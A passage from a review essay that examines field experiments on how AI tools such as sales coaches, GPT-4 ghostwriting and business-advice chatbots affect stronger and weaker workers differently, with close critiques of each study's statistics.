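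The tool reduced the number of bad days, but it also made agents less likely to call themselves "very happy". In interviews, agents described helping customers as rewarding. An agent who solves a problem by clicking on somebody else's answer may feel less stressed but also less proud. This could matter more for strong agents, who have more reason to be proud of their own answers, but the analysis of "very happy" responses doesn't separate agents by skill.

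### The missing comparison of strong and weak workers

The meal delivery company's results by experience level measure who gained from the suggestions, not who gained from having a chatbot answer first. The shopping site's data don't identify the agents who took over. The Taobao trial is therefore the best opportunity to test whether hand-overs favour experts, because it randomised whether the AI or a worker answered eligible customers first.

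Wang and colleagues could run at least a rough test with data they already have. The data include each worker's time in the job and performance before the trial, which they used to match chats. They could divide workers into a stronger and a weaker half and compare supervisors with the control group within each half, so that regression to the mean would affect both groups equally.

The test would be more informative about speed than about ratings. The effect on ratings in eligible chats has a standard error of 0.114, and the difference between two halves would have a standard error about twice as large. Its 95 percent margin of error would be

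$$1.96 \times 2 \times 0.114 \approx 0.45 \text{ points}$$

which is more than the average loss of 0.41. Strong workers could prevent the entire loss while weak workers suffered twice the average, and the trial would detect it, but it could easily miss a difference half that size. For the length of eligible chats, the margin would be about 13 percentage points, so a moderately large difference in time saved would show up. Chats outside the AI's reach would give a more precise answer about ratings, with a margin of about 0.13 points, but only about the spillover to other work. To learn who is better at rescuing a failed chat, Alibaba would probably need a longer trial, or one in which the AI handled a larger share of the customers.

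## AI coaching for sales agents

An AI coach analyses sales agents' finished calls and tells them what to do differently next time. The telemarketing bot, by contrast, finished its part before Maria joined a call, and Ana saw suggested replies while she was chatting. Luo, Qin and colleagues tested an AI coach in three randomised experiments at two financial technology companies. Their paper, *Coaching Sales Agents?*, appeared in the Journal of Marketing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

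*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system at an Asian financial services company, where new employees phoned people with overdue loans. The software transcribed recorded calls, compared the employee's words with good examples in a knowledge bank, and looked for mistakes such as vague information or insults. The next day, the employee got an email with the relevant parts of the transcript, the mistakes highlighted, and better wording for each.

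Suppose Maria told a customer yesterday that the card's annual fee was "not that much". This morning, the AI coach emails her, highlighting the phrase and suggesting that she give the exact fee and then mention the free travel insurance. It won't prompt her when the next customer complains about the fee, so the advice helps only if she remembers it. If coaching raises her sales, she has probably learned something. Coached agents work without the AI on every call, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to study outages to see how support agents managed without their AI assistant.

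### Middle-ranked agents gained most

The first experiment randomly assigned 429 sales agents to train on the job with either the AI coach or a human coach. Compared with similar agents who had human coaches, middle-ranked agents gained the most from the AI coach, while the extra gains were small for both bottom-ranked and top-ranked agents.

Compared with human coaching, the AI coach therefore narrowed the gap between middle and top agents but widened the gap between middle and bottom agents. A study of only the best and worst agents could have missed this. The telemarketing experiment included only the top and bottom thirds, so nobody knows whether the middle third gained more or less than either group.

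Random assignment of agents makes this a cleaner test than the support rollout, and regression to the mean should affect agents with both kinds of coach equally. The sample is not huge, though. If the three ranks were equal in size, each had about 71 agents per type of coach. Without adjusting for earlier performance, the margin of error for the difference between two ranks' gains would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{71.5}} \approx 0.46 \text{ standard deviations}$$

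Adjusting for earlier sales could make the comparison much more precise.

The control group needs more care, because agents without the AI coach still had a coach. For agents of rank $q$, let $A_q$ be the gain from AI coaching over no coaching, and $H_q$ the gain from human coaching over no coaching. The experiment estimates $A_q - H_q$. A small figure for the weakest agents could mean that the AI taught them little, or that human managers were already good at teaching them. Here is an invented case in which the AI coach helps everybody equally:

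| Rank | Gain from AI coach | Gain from human coach | Advantage of the AI coach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Middle | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Top | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

This could happen if managers put most of their effort into struggling agents, got on well with their top agents and neglected everyone else. The gains would then be largest for mid-ranked agents, even though the AI coach had no particular problem coaching the weakest or the strongest. The last column is the relevant one for a company that already coaches its agents, and the first is for a company that can't afford human coaches.

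### Too much advice for weaker agents

Luo and colleagues think the AI coach gave the weakest agents more feedback than they could absorb. Tong and colleagues' figures show how this might happen. At the company they studied, the AI found about 24 mistakes per email and suggested 1.9 corrections for each. Human managers, who also assessed five calls per employee each day, found about 11 mistakes and suggested 1.2 corrections for each. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 46 suggestions a day from the AI and 13 from a manager. Weak agents may not know which of the 46 to start with, while agents who already sell well can skim them for the few that matter.

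But the new employees in that study coped rather well. The researchers counted the mistakes from the first week that no longer appeared in the feedback in the fourth week. Employees with AI feedback had corrected about 16, compared with 6 for those with managers' feedback. The AI had pointed out about 2.2 times as many mistakes as the managers, but the number of corrections was 2.8 times as high. So much detailed advice evidently didn't overwhelm the average beginner, though it could still have overwhelmed the weakest ones.

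The second sales experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. The researchers limited how much feedback the AI coach gave a new sample of 100 bottom-ranked agents, and the agents' performance improved substantially. This is the best evidence that the amount of advice was part of the problem, because it comes from changing that amount rather than asking agents why they had struggled.

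It's less clear whether the agents needed less advice or better-chosen advice. A coach that lists only an agent's three most expensive mistakes reduces the amount of advice, but it also prioritizes what the agent should work on first. A test could separate the two effects by cutting suggestions at random for some agents and by importance for others. The original experiment left out stronger agents, so it doesn't show whether a shorter list would have helped them too.

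### Distrust of advice from AI

According to Luo and colleagues, top-ranked agents learned less from the AI coach than they could have because they showed the strongest aversion to it. Aversion here means thinking less of advice because it comes from an algorithm, however good the advice is.

Tong and colleagues measured the effect of that label separately from the effect of the advice. The company had randomly divided 265 new employees into four groups. Some got feedback from AI and others from managers, and the email named the source either truthfully or falsely. The table shows how much the average employee collected per day, in local currency.

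| Who produced the feedback | Email named AI | Email named a manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback from AI raised collections by 12.9 percent compared with feedback from managers, averaged over feedback labeled as coming from AI and feedback labeled as coming from managers. Naming AI as the source lowered collections by 5.4 percent. A company that told employees the true source would gain 6.9 percent by switching to AI, with collections of 11,212 instead of 10,489. In a survey afterwards, employees who believed that AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs.

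The precise percentages warrant some caution because the results are surprisingly regular. Within each group, most employees' collections rose by similar amounts, and earlier collections predicted later ones one for one, a relation that regression to the mean should normally weaken.

The AI label did less harm to employees who had been there longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might therefore give veterans AI feedback and leave novices to human managers. But all the employees were still on probation, and the longest-serving had been there seven months. The experiment can compare employees in their second and sixth months, but we can learn little from it about people with ten years' experience. It also doesn't contradict the finding that the best sales agents disliked the AI coach most, because time in the job is different from performance rank.

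A simpler explanation for the best sales agents' small gains is that they had little left to learn. The most skilled support agents also gained almost nothing from live suggestions, although they used about as many as everyone else. If the AI coach had nothing useful to teach the best sales agents, making them like it wouldn't help. The third experiment gives some evidence on this.

### Managers who pass on the AI's advice

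For the third experiment, Luo and colleagues recruited a new sample of 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents. Some had the AI coach, some had a human coach, and the rest had a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. At both ranks, agents with this combined coaching did better than agents with either kind of coach alone, and bottom-ranked agents gained more from it than top-ranked ones.

The improvement among top-ranked agents suggests that they still had something to learn and that it mattered who gave them the feedback. But a manager can also leave out half of the list, explain why a phrase annoys customers, or notice that an agent is already upset. Combining AI with a manager could therefore reduce both overload and aversion, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the improvement. Tong and colleagues' false labels are a cleaner test of aversion because they changed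 only the stated source of the feedback. In practice, having a manager deliver the feedback avoids the need to lie to agents about its source.

Having managers deliver the AI's feedback takes up their time, though perhaps less than ordinary coaching does. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, each of the six managers supervised about 22 employees and assessed about 110 calls a day. If AI listened to the calls and the manager spent three minutes talking to each employee, the conversations would take about 66 minutes.

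For the manager, this arrangement is a sequential division of labour, since the AI finds the mistakes and the manager does the harder job of explaining them. By the reasoning of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, that should favour managers who are good at explaining. Among the agents, it helped those at the bottom more than those at the top. Who gains can therefore depend on whose job we look at. It would be useful to know whether the agents' gains came mostly from a few talented managers.

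### Where coaching fits in the claim

Coaching fits neither of the two arrangements in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim, because the agent still makes the same calls and the AI gives her no advice during them. If we extended the claim to say that AI advice favours novices, we would expect the weakest agents to gain most from the AI coach, but in the first experiment they didn't. When a manager passed on the AI's advice, the results fit that prediction better, at least when comparing the weakest agents with the top ones.

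| AI help in sales | Compared with | Who gained most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot finds the leads | No bot | Top agents (bottom also tested) |
| AI coach | Human coach | Middle-ranked agents |
| Manager passes on the AI's feedback | AI coach or human coach alone | Bottom-ranked agents (top also tested) |

The last two rows come from the same series of experiments, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the first row, where Jia and colleagues studied a different tool and used a control group without AI. Even so, the coaching experiments show that who benefits from AI advice depends partly on the amount of advice and the person who delivers it.

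Live suggestions probably did more for weak agents partly because they are easier to use. Ana sees a line or two when she needs it, and can send a good reply without understanding why it is good. Maria has to read the coach's comments, work out which ones apply to the next customer and remember them under pressure, which may be hardest for weak agents.

A newer field experiment shows how much the arrangement can matter even when the tool stays the same. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, studied sales experts at a multinational pharmaceutical company. They classified each expert as an "adaptor", who prefers to improve existing methods, or an "innovator", who prefers to try new ones. One group got a standard version of an AI tool, another got an arrangement tailored to their thinking style, and a control group worked as before.

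People using AI tailored to their personality sold 16 percent more and booked 40 percent more meetings, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. With the standard version, both fell by 20 percent. If both sales figures are relative to the control group, the tailored group sold 45 percent more than the standard group (1.16 ÷ 0.80 = 1.45).

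Krakowski and colleagues changed work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Interviews and similar evidence suggest that the standard version left people confused about their role. The experiment supports the idea that how work is arranged affects whether AI helps at all. The published results compare people by how they think rather than how well they sell, so they don't show whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak sellers.

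### Coaching with newer AI

The AI coaches in the 2021 studies searched for mistakes and retrieved suggested wording. A current language model can also answer Maria's questions, play a difficult customer, or limit itself to one comment a day if a manager asks it to. This makes overload much easier to fix. Aversion could be harder to fix, since labeling feedback as AI-generated did harm even when a human had produced it, though people who use AI every day may mind it less.

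Early tests of language models as coaches are encouraging. In *ACE* (2024), people negotiated to buy a used car, and those who got feedback from an AI did better in their next negotiation than those who got none. In a pilot with 100 online participants, the coached group improved significantly more than the control group. The researchers then wrote a second scenario, in case people had only learned tricks for buying cars. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that personal feedback from an AI improved all six measured aspects of empathic communication. The AI coach also worked better than a training video at teaching people to encourage others to say more, acknowledge their feelings and show that they had understood them. Adding the video to the AI coach made no significant difference.

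Selling a credit card requires both negotiation and empathy, but neither test measured sales to real customers. East Carolina University's *Study shows benefit with GenAI for sales* (2026) reports that among 161 salespeople at a large company that sells to other businesses, use of generative AI was associated with better performance at all levels of experience. AI may not have caused the difference, because better salespeople, or those with more supportive bosses, may have used it more.

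Companies may also have less reason to coach weak sellers than they did in 2021. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a randomised trial of his company's AI sales agent. The trial included 20 websites that also had human chat staff. Working alone, the AI got 11.26 percent of the visitors it chatted with to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20 percent for the staff. Each AI conversation cost 1.8 percent as much as a conversation with staff.

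A test of live suggestions in sales would be the most useful evidence for the main claim, since the best-known studies compare a hand-over in sales with live suggestions in technical support. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered such a trial in May 2026. A large technology firm randomly gave some of its sales and support workers a set of generative AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. The experiment covered thousands of workers over several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Bloom and Moore plan to compare effects by skill and time in the job, and to check whether any gains come from people learning or from weaker workers leaving.

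Workers in the trial got several tools at once, so any difference may not come from the live suggestions. The researchers also registered their plan after the main experiment had run and the firm had analysed how often workers pitched and won sales, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard against choosing outcomes that look good. Still, if the firm separates its sales workers from its support workers, the trial could show whether this kind of assistant favours the same kinds of workers in both jobs.

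## Advertising copy and consulting: the same model used in different ways

The sales and support studies differ in their companies, customers and software, as well as in how people and AI split the work. A cleaner test keeps the task and the AI the same and changes only how people use the AI. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) reports an experiment like this with people writing advertisements.

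### Ghostwriter or sounding board

The task was to write an ad for a protective iPhone case. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the 355 participants were college-educated people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only some were marketing experts.

One group worked without AI. Another used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a ghostwriter that took the main role in writing. A third group wrote the ads themselves and used GPT-4 as a sounding board that gave them feedback. Suppose Tom, who has never worked in marketing, writes "A strong case for your phone". The sounding board might suggest naming a specific benefit, such as surviving a fall onto concrete, and Tom would have to find the words. The ghostwriter would give him a finished ad to accept or change.

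Chen and Chan measured quality by the number of clicks the ads got on major social media platforms.

| How people used GPT-4 | Non-experts, compared with no AI | Experts, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghostwriter | No significant benefit | Worse ads |
| Sounding board | Better ads | No clear change |

In these results, both modes narrowed the gap between experts and non-experts, but the sounding board did so by improving the non-experts' work and the ghostwriter by making the experts' work worse. A company would want the first effect but not the second, and a study that reported only the size of the gap would not show which had occurred.

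Three conditions and two levels of expertise make six groups, with about 59 people in each if they were equal in size. With groups this small, only fairly large differences between experts and non-experts would show up reliably. The experiment also compares marketers with people from outside marketing, while the telemarketing and support studies compare stronger and weaker workers in the same job. Even a weak copywriter may know a lot that Tom doesn't.

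### Do the two modes match the two arrangements?

The sounding board is a good example of side-by-side assistance because the person does the writing and decides which of its comments to use. Non-experts gained the most from it, as we would expect from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim.

Using GPT-4 as a ghostwriter looks like a sequential division of labour, because GPT-4 writes first and the person edits. Under the claim, this should favour experts, but here it harmed them. So half of the claim, taken literally, fails in the experiment that comes closest to testing it.

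The longer version of the claim fits the evidence better, because it is about AI that does the front-end work and passes on the harder part. The telemarketing bot took over the dull stage and gave agents more time for persuasion, which the best agents were good at. The ghostwriter took over the stage where a marketer's skill matters most and left some editing. Whether AI leaves experts the part they do best may therefore matter more than whether it goes first.

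In the support study, Ana's assistant wrote replies that she could send unchanged, so it was closer to a ghostwriter working one message at a time than to a sounding board. Yet weak support agents gained a lot from it, while Chen and Chan's non-experts gained nothing significant from ghostwriting. This may be because a reply about payroll software only has to be correct and polite, while an ad has to catch someone's attention. The support assistant had also learned from the company's best agents, whereas GPT-4 had no special knowledge of which iPhone case ads get clicks. "Side-by-side assistance" covers both writing for people and commenting on what they write, and in the ad experiment, who gained depended on which of the two the model did.

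### Anchoring on the first draft

Chen and Chan attribute the experts' losses to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. An expert starting from a blank page might think of a joke about dropping a phone in the toilet, but one who starts from GPT-4's competent paragraph about "sleek protection" is more likely to polish it.

*Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026), a theoretical paper that reviews the experiment, reports that people who used the model as a ghostwriter revised their drafts less, and that their ads resembled one another more than those in any other condition. When the model was used as a sounding board, the non-experts' ads became closer in meaning to the experts' ads.

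This fits anchoring, but the two modes differ in more than the starting point. With the sounding board, people wrote before they saw anything from the AI, and it gave them comments instead of text. A third mode, in which GPT-4 writes a complete ad only after the person has finished one, could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the kind of help. If experts did well in that mode, the problem would be the order, but if they still did badly, it would be having a ready-made ad to fall back on.

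Fewer revisions could also mean that people with a decent draft stopped sooner. They would then make too few revisions, whereas anchoring would keep their revisions too close to the draft. A company could discourage early stopping by paying for better results, but extra pay wouldn't necessarily help someone who can no longer think of a different idea.

### Consultants who chose their own way of working

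In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) let 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group use GPT-4 however they liked. All the consultants were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. The researchers used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023 and first released their results that September.

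Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in writing prompts. Since 97.6 percent of those with access used the AI at least once, the effect of access is nearly the same as the effect of use.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ranged from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this well. Consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of the questions and worked 25 percent faster. MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 4.4 without AI to 5.7 with GPT-4 (30 percent higher) and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training (34 percent higher). The gain was only 12 to 14 percent when product design students scored the shoe ideas one by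 one for creativity, but when design students graded all 18 answers, it was larger than the gain the MBA students found.

### Did weaker consultants really gain more?

In the best-known result, from the 2023 version, consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved by 43 percent with AI, while those above average improved by 17 percent. The published article shows this comparison in a chart without the percentages, but still concludes that AI may be a significant equaliser in high-end knowledge work.

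The chart compares the AI users' scores on the first task with their scores on the second, and leaves out the consultants without AI. Regression to the mean distorts this kind of comparison most.

The published estimates suggest that the problem is large. Among consultants in the same condition, those who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, on average, so most of the gap between the two halves would disappear by itself on the second task. The table illustrates this with invented first-task averages of 4 for the bottom half and 5 for the top half. The rest of the table uses the published figures and assumes that AI adds the same 1.39 points for everyone.

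| | First task | Second task without AI | Second task with AI | Apparent gain from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | 4.00 | 4.29 | 5.68 | 42% |
| Top half | 5.00 | 4.46 | 5.85 | 17% |

The apparent gains nearly match the well-known 43 and 17 percent, even though the AI helped both halves equally. The true gains in this example, measured against similar consultants without AI, are 32 and 31 percent.

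This doesn't prove that AI had no equalising effect. The figure of 0.17 pools consultants with and without AI, and the first score may have predicted the second better among those without it. At the extreme, if it predicted nothing among AI users, the figure for the others would be about

$$\frac{0.174}{130/385} \approx 0.52$$

because they made up 130 of the 385 consultants. The true gains would then be about 40 percent for the bottom half and 24 percent for the top half, which is a real narrowing but a smaller one than the headline figures imply. Comparing each half with the control group would settle the matter, and the researchers have the data to do it.

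The final scores also give little sign that AI made consultants more equal, since they were more spread out with AI than without it. The standard deviation was 0.45 points among consultants without AI, 0.52 among those with GPT-4 and training, and 0.61 among those with GPT-4 alone. Perhaps AI changed which consultants scored highest, because some were better at using it, but did not narrow the gaps between them.

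### A task that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the materials.

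| | Correct answers | Average time | Persuasiveness and coherence, from 1 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points across the two AI groups, but the recommendations sounded better, even when they were wrong. A manager who reads only the final memo would have trouble noticing the problem.

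The training seems to have lowered accuracy, though the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10 percent level. The same training had helped on the shoe task. Both tasks count as complex in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, so complexity alone doesn't explain why AI helped with one and did harm with the other. The researchers call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", meaning that tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it.

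According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, AI did not narrow the gap between consultants on the brand case. Consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, but that figure includes consultants who worked without AI, so it doesn't show that newcomers were more easily misled by AI.

The brand case is also the most dated result. A 2026 model could very likely combine a spreadsheet with interview notes correctly. Newer models will still get some tasks wrong, but those tasks will be harder to recognise, so the consultants who can recognise them may gain more.

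### Centaurs and cyborgs

Two ways of using GPT-4 stood out among the consultants who did well. The 2023 version uses the term "centaurs" for people who divided the subtasks between themselves and the AI. A centaur might use the interviews to decide which brand to back and then have GPT-4 draft the memo. "Cyborgs" worked with the AI line by line, editing its sentences, asking it to try again and sometimes writing a paragraph with it.

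These styles resemble the two arrangements in the main claim. Centaurs divide the labour, and cyborgs work side by side with the AI. Comparing the two groups can't show which style suits whom, because the consultants chose their own style. A consultant who understood the case well would find it easy to decide which parts to keep, and would probably have answered correctly without AI too. The styles also came from looking at successful users. Some of the people who failed may have divided the work just as neatly but given GPT-4 the wrong parts.

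Unlike the telemarketing agents, centaurs can also change the division of work at any moment, so dividing it well is part of the consultant's skill. Maria's company decided what the bot would do, and she couldn't take a stage back from it.

The same caution applies to copying. Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text did better on the shoe task and worse on the brand case, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. One would expect this if the effect of copying depends on how good the text is, but nobody was assigned to copy. The training was the only part of the consultants' use of AI that the researchers randomised, and it didn't include instructions to be centaurs or cyborgs.

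### Do people with AI stop too soon?

The consultants' results are consistent with the idea that AI makes people stop early. On the shoe task, they had to stay until the time was up, and quality rose with AI. On the brand case, they could leave when they finished, and those with AI left sooner and were wrong more often. This is only a hint, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. An experiment with illustrators studied stopping in much more detail.

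In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025; a different Chen) recruited 219 professional and student artists in August and September 2024. Each artist illustrated two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each illustration and prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Everyone made the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, a Chinese tool that turns written descriptions into images, and the other 51 again worked without it. The artists recorded their work on video so that expert judges could score each picture's progress at 15-minute intervals.

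| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to reach a score of about 53 out of 100 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Point after which more work added little measurable quality | About 120 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Most common finishing times | The 150-minute limit | A new peak at about 60 minutes |

AI gave the artists a large head start, but further work then improved their pictures less, so they stopped earlier. Access to the tool cut the average time by 24 minutes, while average quality rose by a statistically insignificant 0.15 standard deviations. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the pictures made with AI were no longer significantly better than those made without it.

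The artists seem to have been just as willing to trade time for quality with AI as without it. In both cases, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had added 10 points less to the picture's quality. But AI changed how much quality they could get for their time.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that reduced motivation outweighed the benefits of AI for the 36 percent of artists whose second picture was worse than their first. This is much less convincing, because artists have good and bad days and some passages are harder to illustrate than others. If AI had no effect, about half of the artists would do worse the second time.

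Most of the artists whose quality fell had also spent less time, but so had most of the others. Quality fell for 36 percent of the artists, and 83 percent of those (30 percent of all artists) had cut their time. Among artists whose quality improved, about 73 percent had. If an extra hour of work after using the AI adds almost nothing to quality, skipping that hour can't lower quality much.

The evidence that experts in particular lose out is weaker still. Artists at all skill levels cut their time by similar amounts. Those in the lowest quarter on the first picture gained the most quality, but the differences between the quarters could be due to chance. Stopping early would hurt strong artists more only if their last hour was worth more than other people's. That is plausible, since a weak artist may have run out of ideas by then, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The participants also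 averaged about 23 years old, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design, so few were experts in the sense of having long careers.

AI did weaken the link between the scores of an artist's first and second pictures. The correlation was 0.43 in the control group and 0.13 among artists who used the tool. A rough test puts this difference at the edge of statistical significance. Chen and colleagues think that AI took over much of the drawing, so the scores depended less on technique and more on ideas. This offers another explanation for why experts can lose their advantage. An illustrator who already draws very well, or a copywriter who already writes very well, gains little from a tool that gives everybody adequate technique, however hard they work.

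Reduced effort may be part of why the marketing experts did worse with AI, but anchoring has more direct support in their case. The best agents on Taobao also seemed to do slightly worse with AI, but neither explanation fits them well because they used few of its suggestions.

### Newer tests of how people use AI

Luan, Kim and Zhou (2025) studied people who developed ideas with generative AI over several rounds. As Kalman and Wan describe, participants left to themselves increasingly asked for lists of ideas and did little with them, and their joint creativity didn't improve. In a third study, the researchers told people to exchange criticism with the AI and refine the ideas together, and creativity then improved from round to round. This supports Chen and Chan's finding that feedback can work better than finished text, and suggests that people won't necessarily choose the better mode on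 their own. But the reported comparison is between ways of working, so it doesn't show whether stronger or weaker participants benefited more.

A newer advertising study, described in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, suggests the opposite. Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and two co-authors compared visual ads made by human experts, expert-made ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the ads made entirely by AI got a 19 percent higher click-through rate, while the modified ads did no better than the originals or did worse.

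This study used images rather than text, and the AI changed the experts' work directly instead of giving them comments. Only experts contributed the human work, so the study offers no comparison with beginners. Still, it shows that a complete AI draft isn't always a weak starting point. In 2023, marketing experts could do better than GPT-4's first attempt by ignoring it. If the first attempt is better than what most experts would make, anchoring on it does them much less harm, and editing it may be the bigger risk.

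## Small businesses, debating and programming: results that do not fit the rule

Chen and Chan's non-experts wrote better ads when they did the writing themselves and GPT-4 commented on their drafts. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a similar split of work among 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. The owners could ask GPT-4 for advice and use it as they liked, but the strong owners gained most and the weak ones ended up worse off.

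### A business adviser on WhatsApp

The typical owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Most of the high performers were therefore successful beginners. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to $340 near the top.

The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get an assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number for more detail on one. The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed both groups four times about their revenue and profits and combined the answers into one index.

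| Owners, by earlier performance | Effect of access, in standard deviations | 95 percent confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Lower half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Upper half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The loss among low performers is better established than the gain among high performers. Converted roughly into percentages, the interval for low performers runs from a 3 percent loss to a 13 percent loss, while the one for high performers runs from a 2 percent loss to a 30 percent gain. (The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent.)

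The difference between the two halves is unlikely to be due to chance. Otis and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, along with comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and it remains statistically significant after correcting for all three comparisons. Within each half, they also compared owners who had the assistant with owners who didn't, so regression to the mean shouldn't bias the result as it probably did on Taobao. Because one half lost while the other gained, the gap widened in both money and percentages.

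The profit figures are self-reported, so they are somewhat uncertain. An owner who follows the AI's advice to keep proper records might discover that her business earns less than she thought. But revenue showed a similar pattern, and the surveys showed no clear change in management practices, including record-keeping.

### Similar advice, different choices

Low and high performers used the assistant in much the same way. In the lower half, 88 percent of owners asked at least one question, compared with 84 percent in the upper half. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to, and it was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. It did no better when given the AI's answers.

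The difference seems to come from what owners did with the advice. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions and could act on only a few. When surveyed about what had changed in their business, high performers with the assistant described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. Low performers with the assistant more often mentioned discounts and advertising, which may not bring in enough extra customers to cover their cost.

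Two conversations in the appendix to Otis and colleagues' paper illustrate the difference. A milk seller from the lower half asked what else to sell, and the assistant suggested other dairy products, among other things. The seller tried yogurt, which customers didn't like, and came back for more ideas. A fast food stall owner from the upper half objected that unusual dishes would push prices beyond what local customers could pay, and that feedback from passengers at the bus station might not be reliable. The assistant then offered cheaper versions of its ideas. Two conversations can't show what was typical, but the second owner clearly knew which suggestions to question.

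The published figures make the evidence on discounts less convincing. Without the assistant, 41 percent of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising, and access raised this to about 53 percent. But 55 percent of high performers without the assistant also mentioned them. Access made low performers more like the higher-earning owners in this respect, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. They may do more harm to businesses with thin margins, or take longer than two months to pay off.

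Otis and colleagues also changed their minds about the cause. In the February 2024 version, they thought low performers had done worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but they dropped this explanation after a closer analysis found that both halves asked about similar things. They found both explanations by searching the text after the results were in, and the seven possible mechanisms they had planned to measure showed no consistent pattern. So we can be fairly confident that the assistant widened the gap, but much less confident about why.

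The assistant only made suggestions, and the owners decided what to use. The short form of the claim about integration structure implies that the weaker owners should have gained most. One possible defence is that the claim refers to "real-time" assistance. Ana gets a suggested reply while her customer is waiting and soon sees whether it works. The milk seller got advice on what to sell, but then had to find a supplier, set a price and win over customers without the AI.

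### Students preparing for a debate

In a debating competition at two Spanish universities, people also did the decisive part of the task without AI. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, had 142 students debate one-on-one about policy questions, such as whether the state should set housing prices. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds, but they had to speak and answer their opponents without it. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored each recording.

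The average score was about 2 percent higher with ChatGPT, which could be due to chance. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8 percent higher with it. Other students scored 1.5 percent higher, which could also be due to chance.

The scholarship result is based on very few people, since only about 15 percent of the students had a scholarship, roughly nine with ChatGPT and twelve without. Scholarships also reward academic excellence, which is not the same as debating skill. The students' first-round scores are a better measure of that skill, and they show the same pattern, with gains from ChatGPT in the top half but not the bottom half. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives it as 5.2 percent in one passage and as 2.36 points, or nearly 8 percent of a typical score, in another.

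With ChatGPT, the stronger students, who held scholarships, improved on four of the judges' five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence. The others improved only in the clarity of their position, and their evidence may have become slightly less credible. ChatGPT sometimes invented references in early 2023, so students needed to know which of its facts to trust. The scores suggest that the scholarship holders were better at this.

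Roldán-Monés thinks AI's effect on weaker workers depends on whether they can copy its answers. If they can, they should do at least as well as the AI. In a debate, an opponent may raise a point that nobody prepared for, and a student who doesn't understand the argument can't defend it. This explanation is plausible, but Roldán-Monés overstates the contrast with technical support by saying that agents pasted in the AI's answers more than 80 percent of the time. They used only 38 percent of the suggestions.

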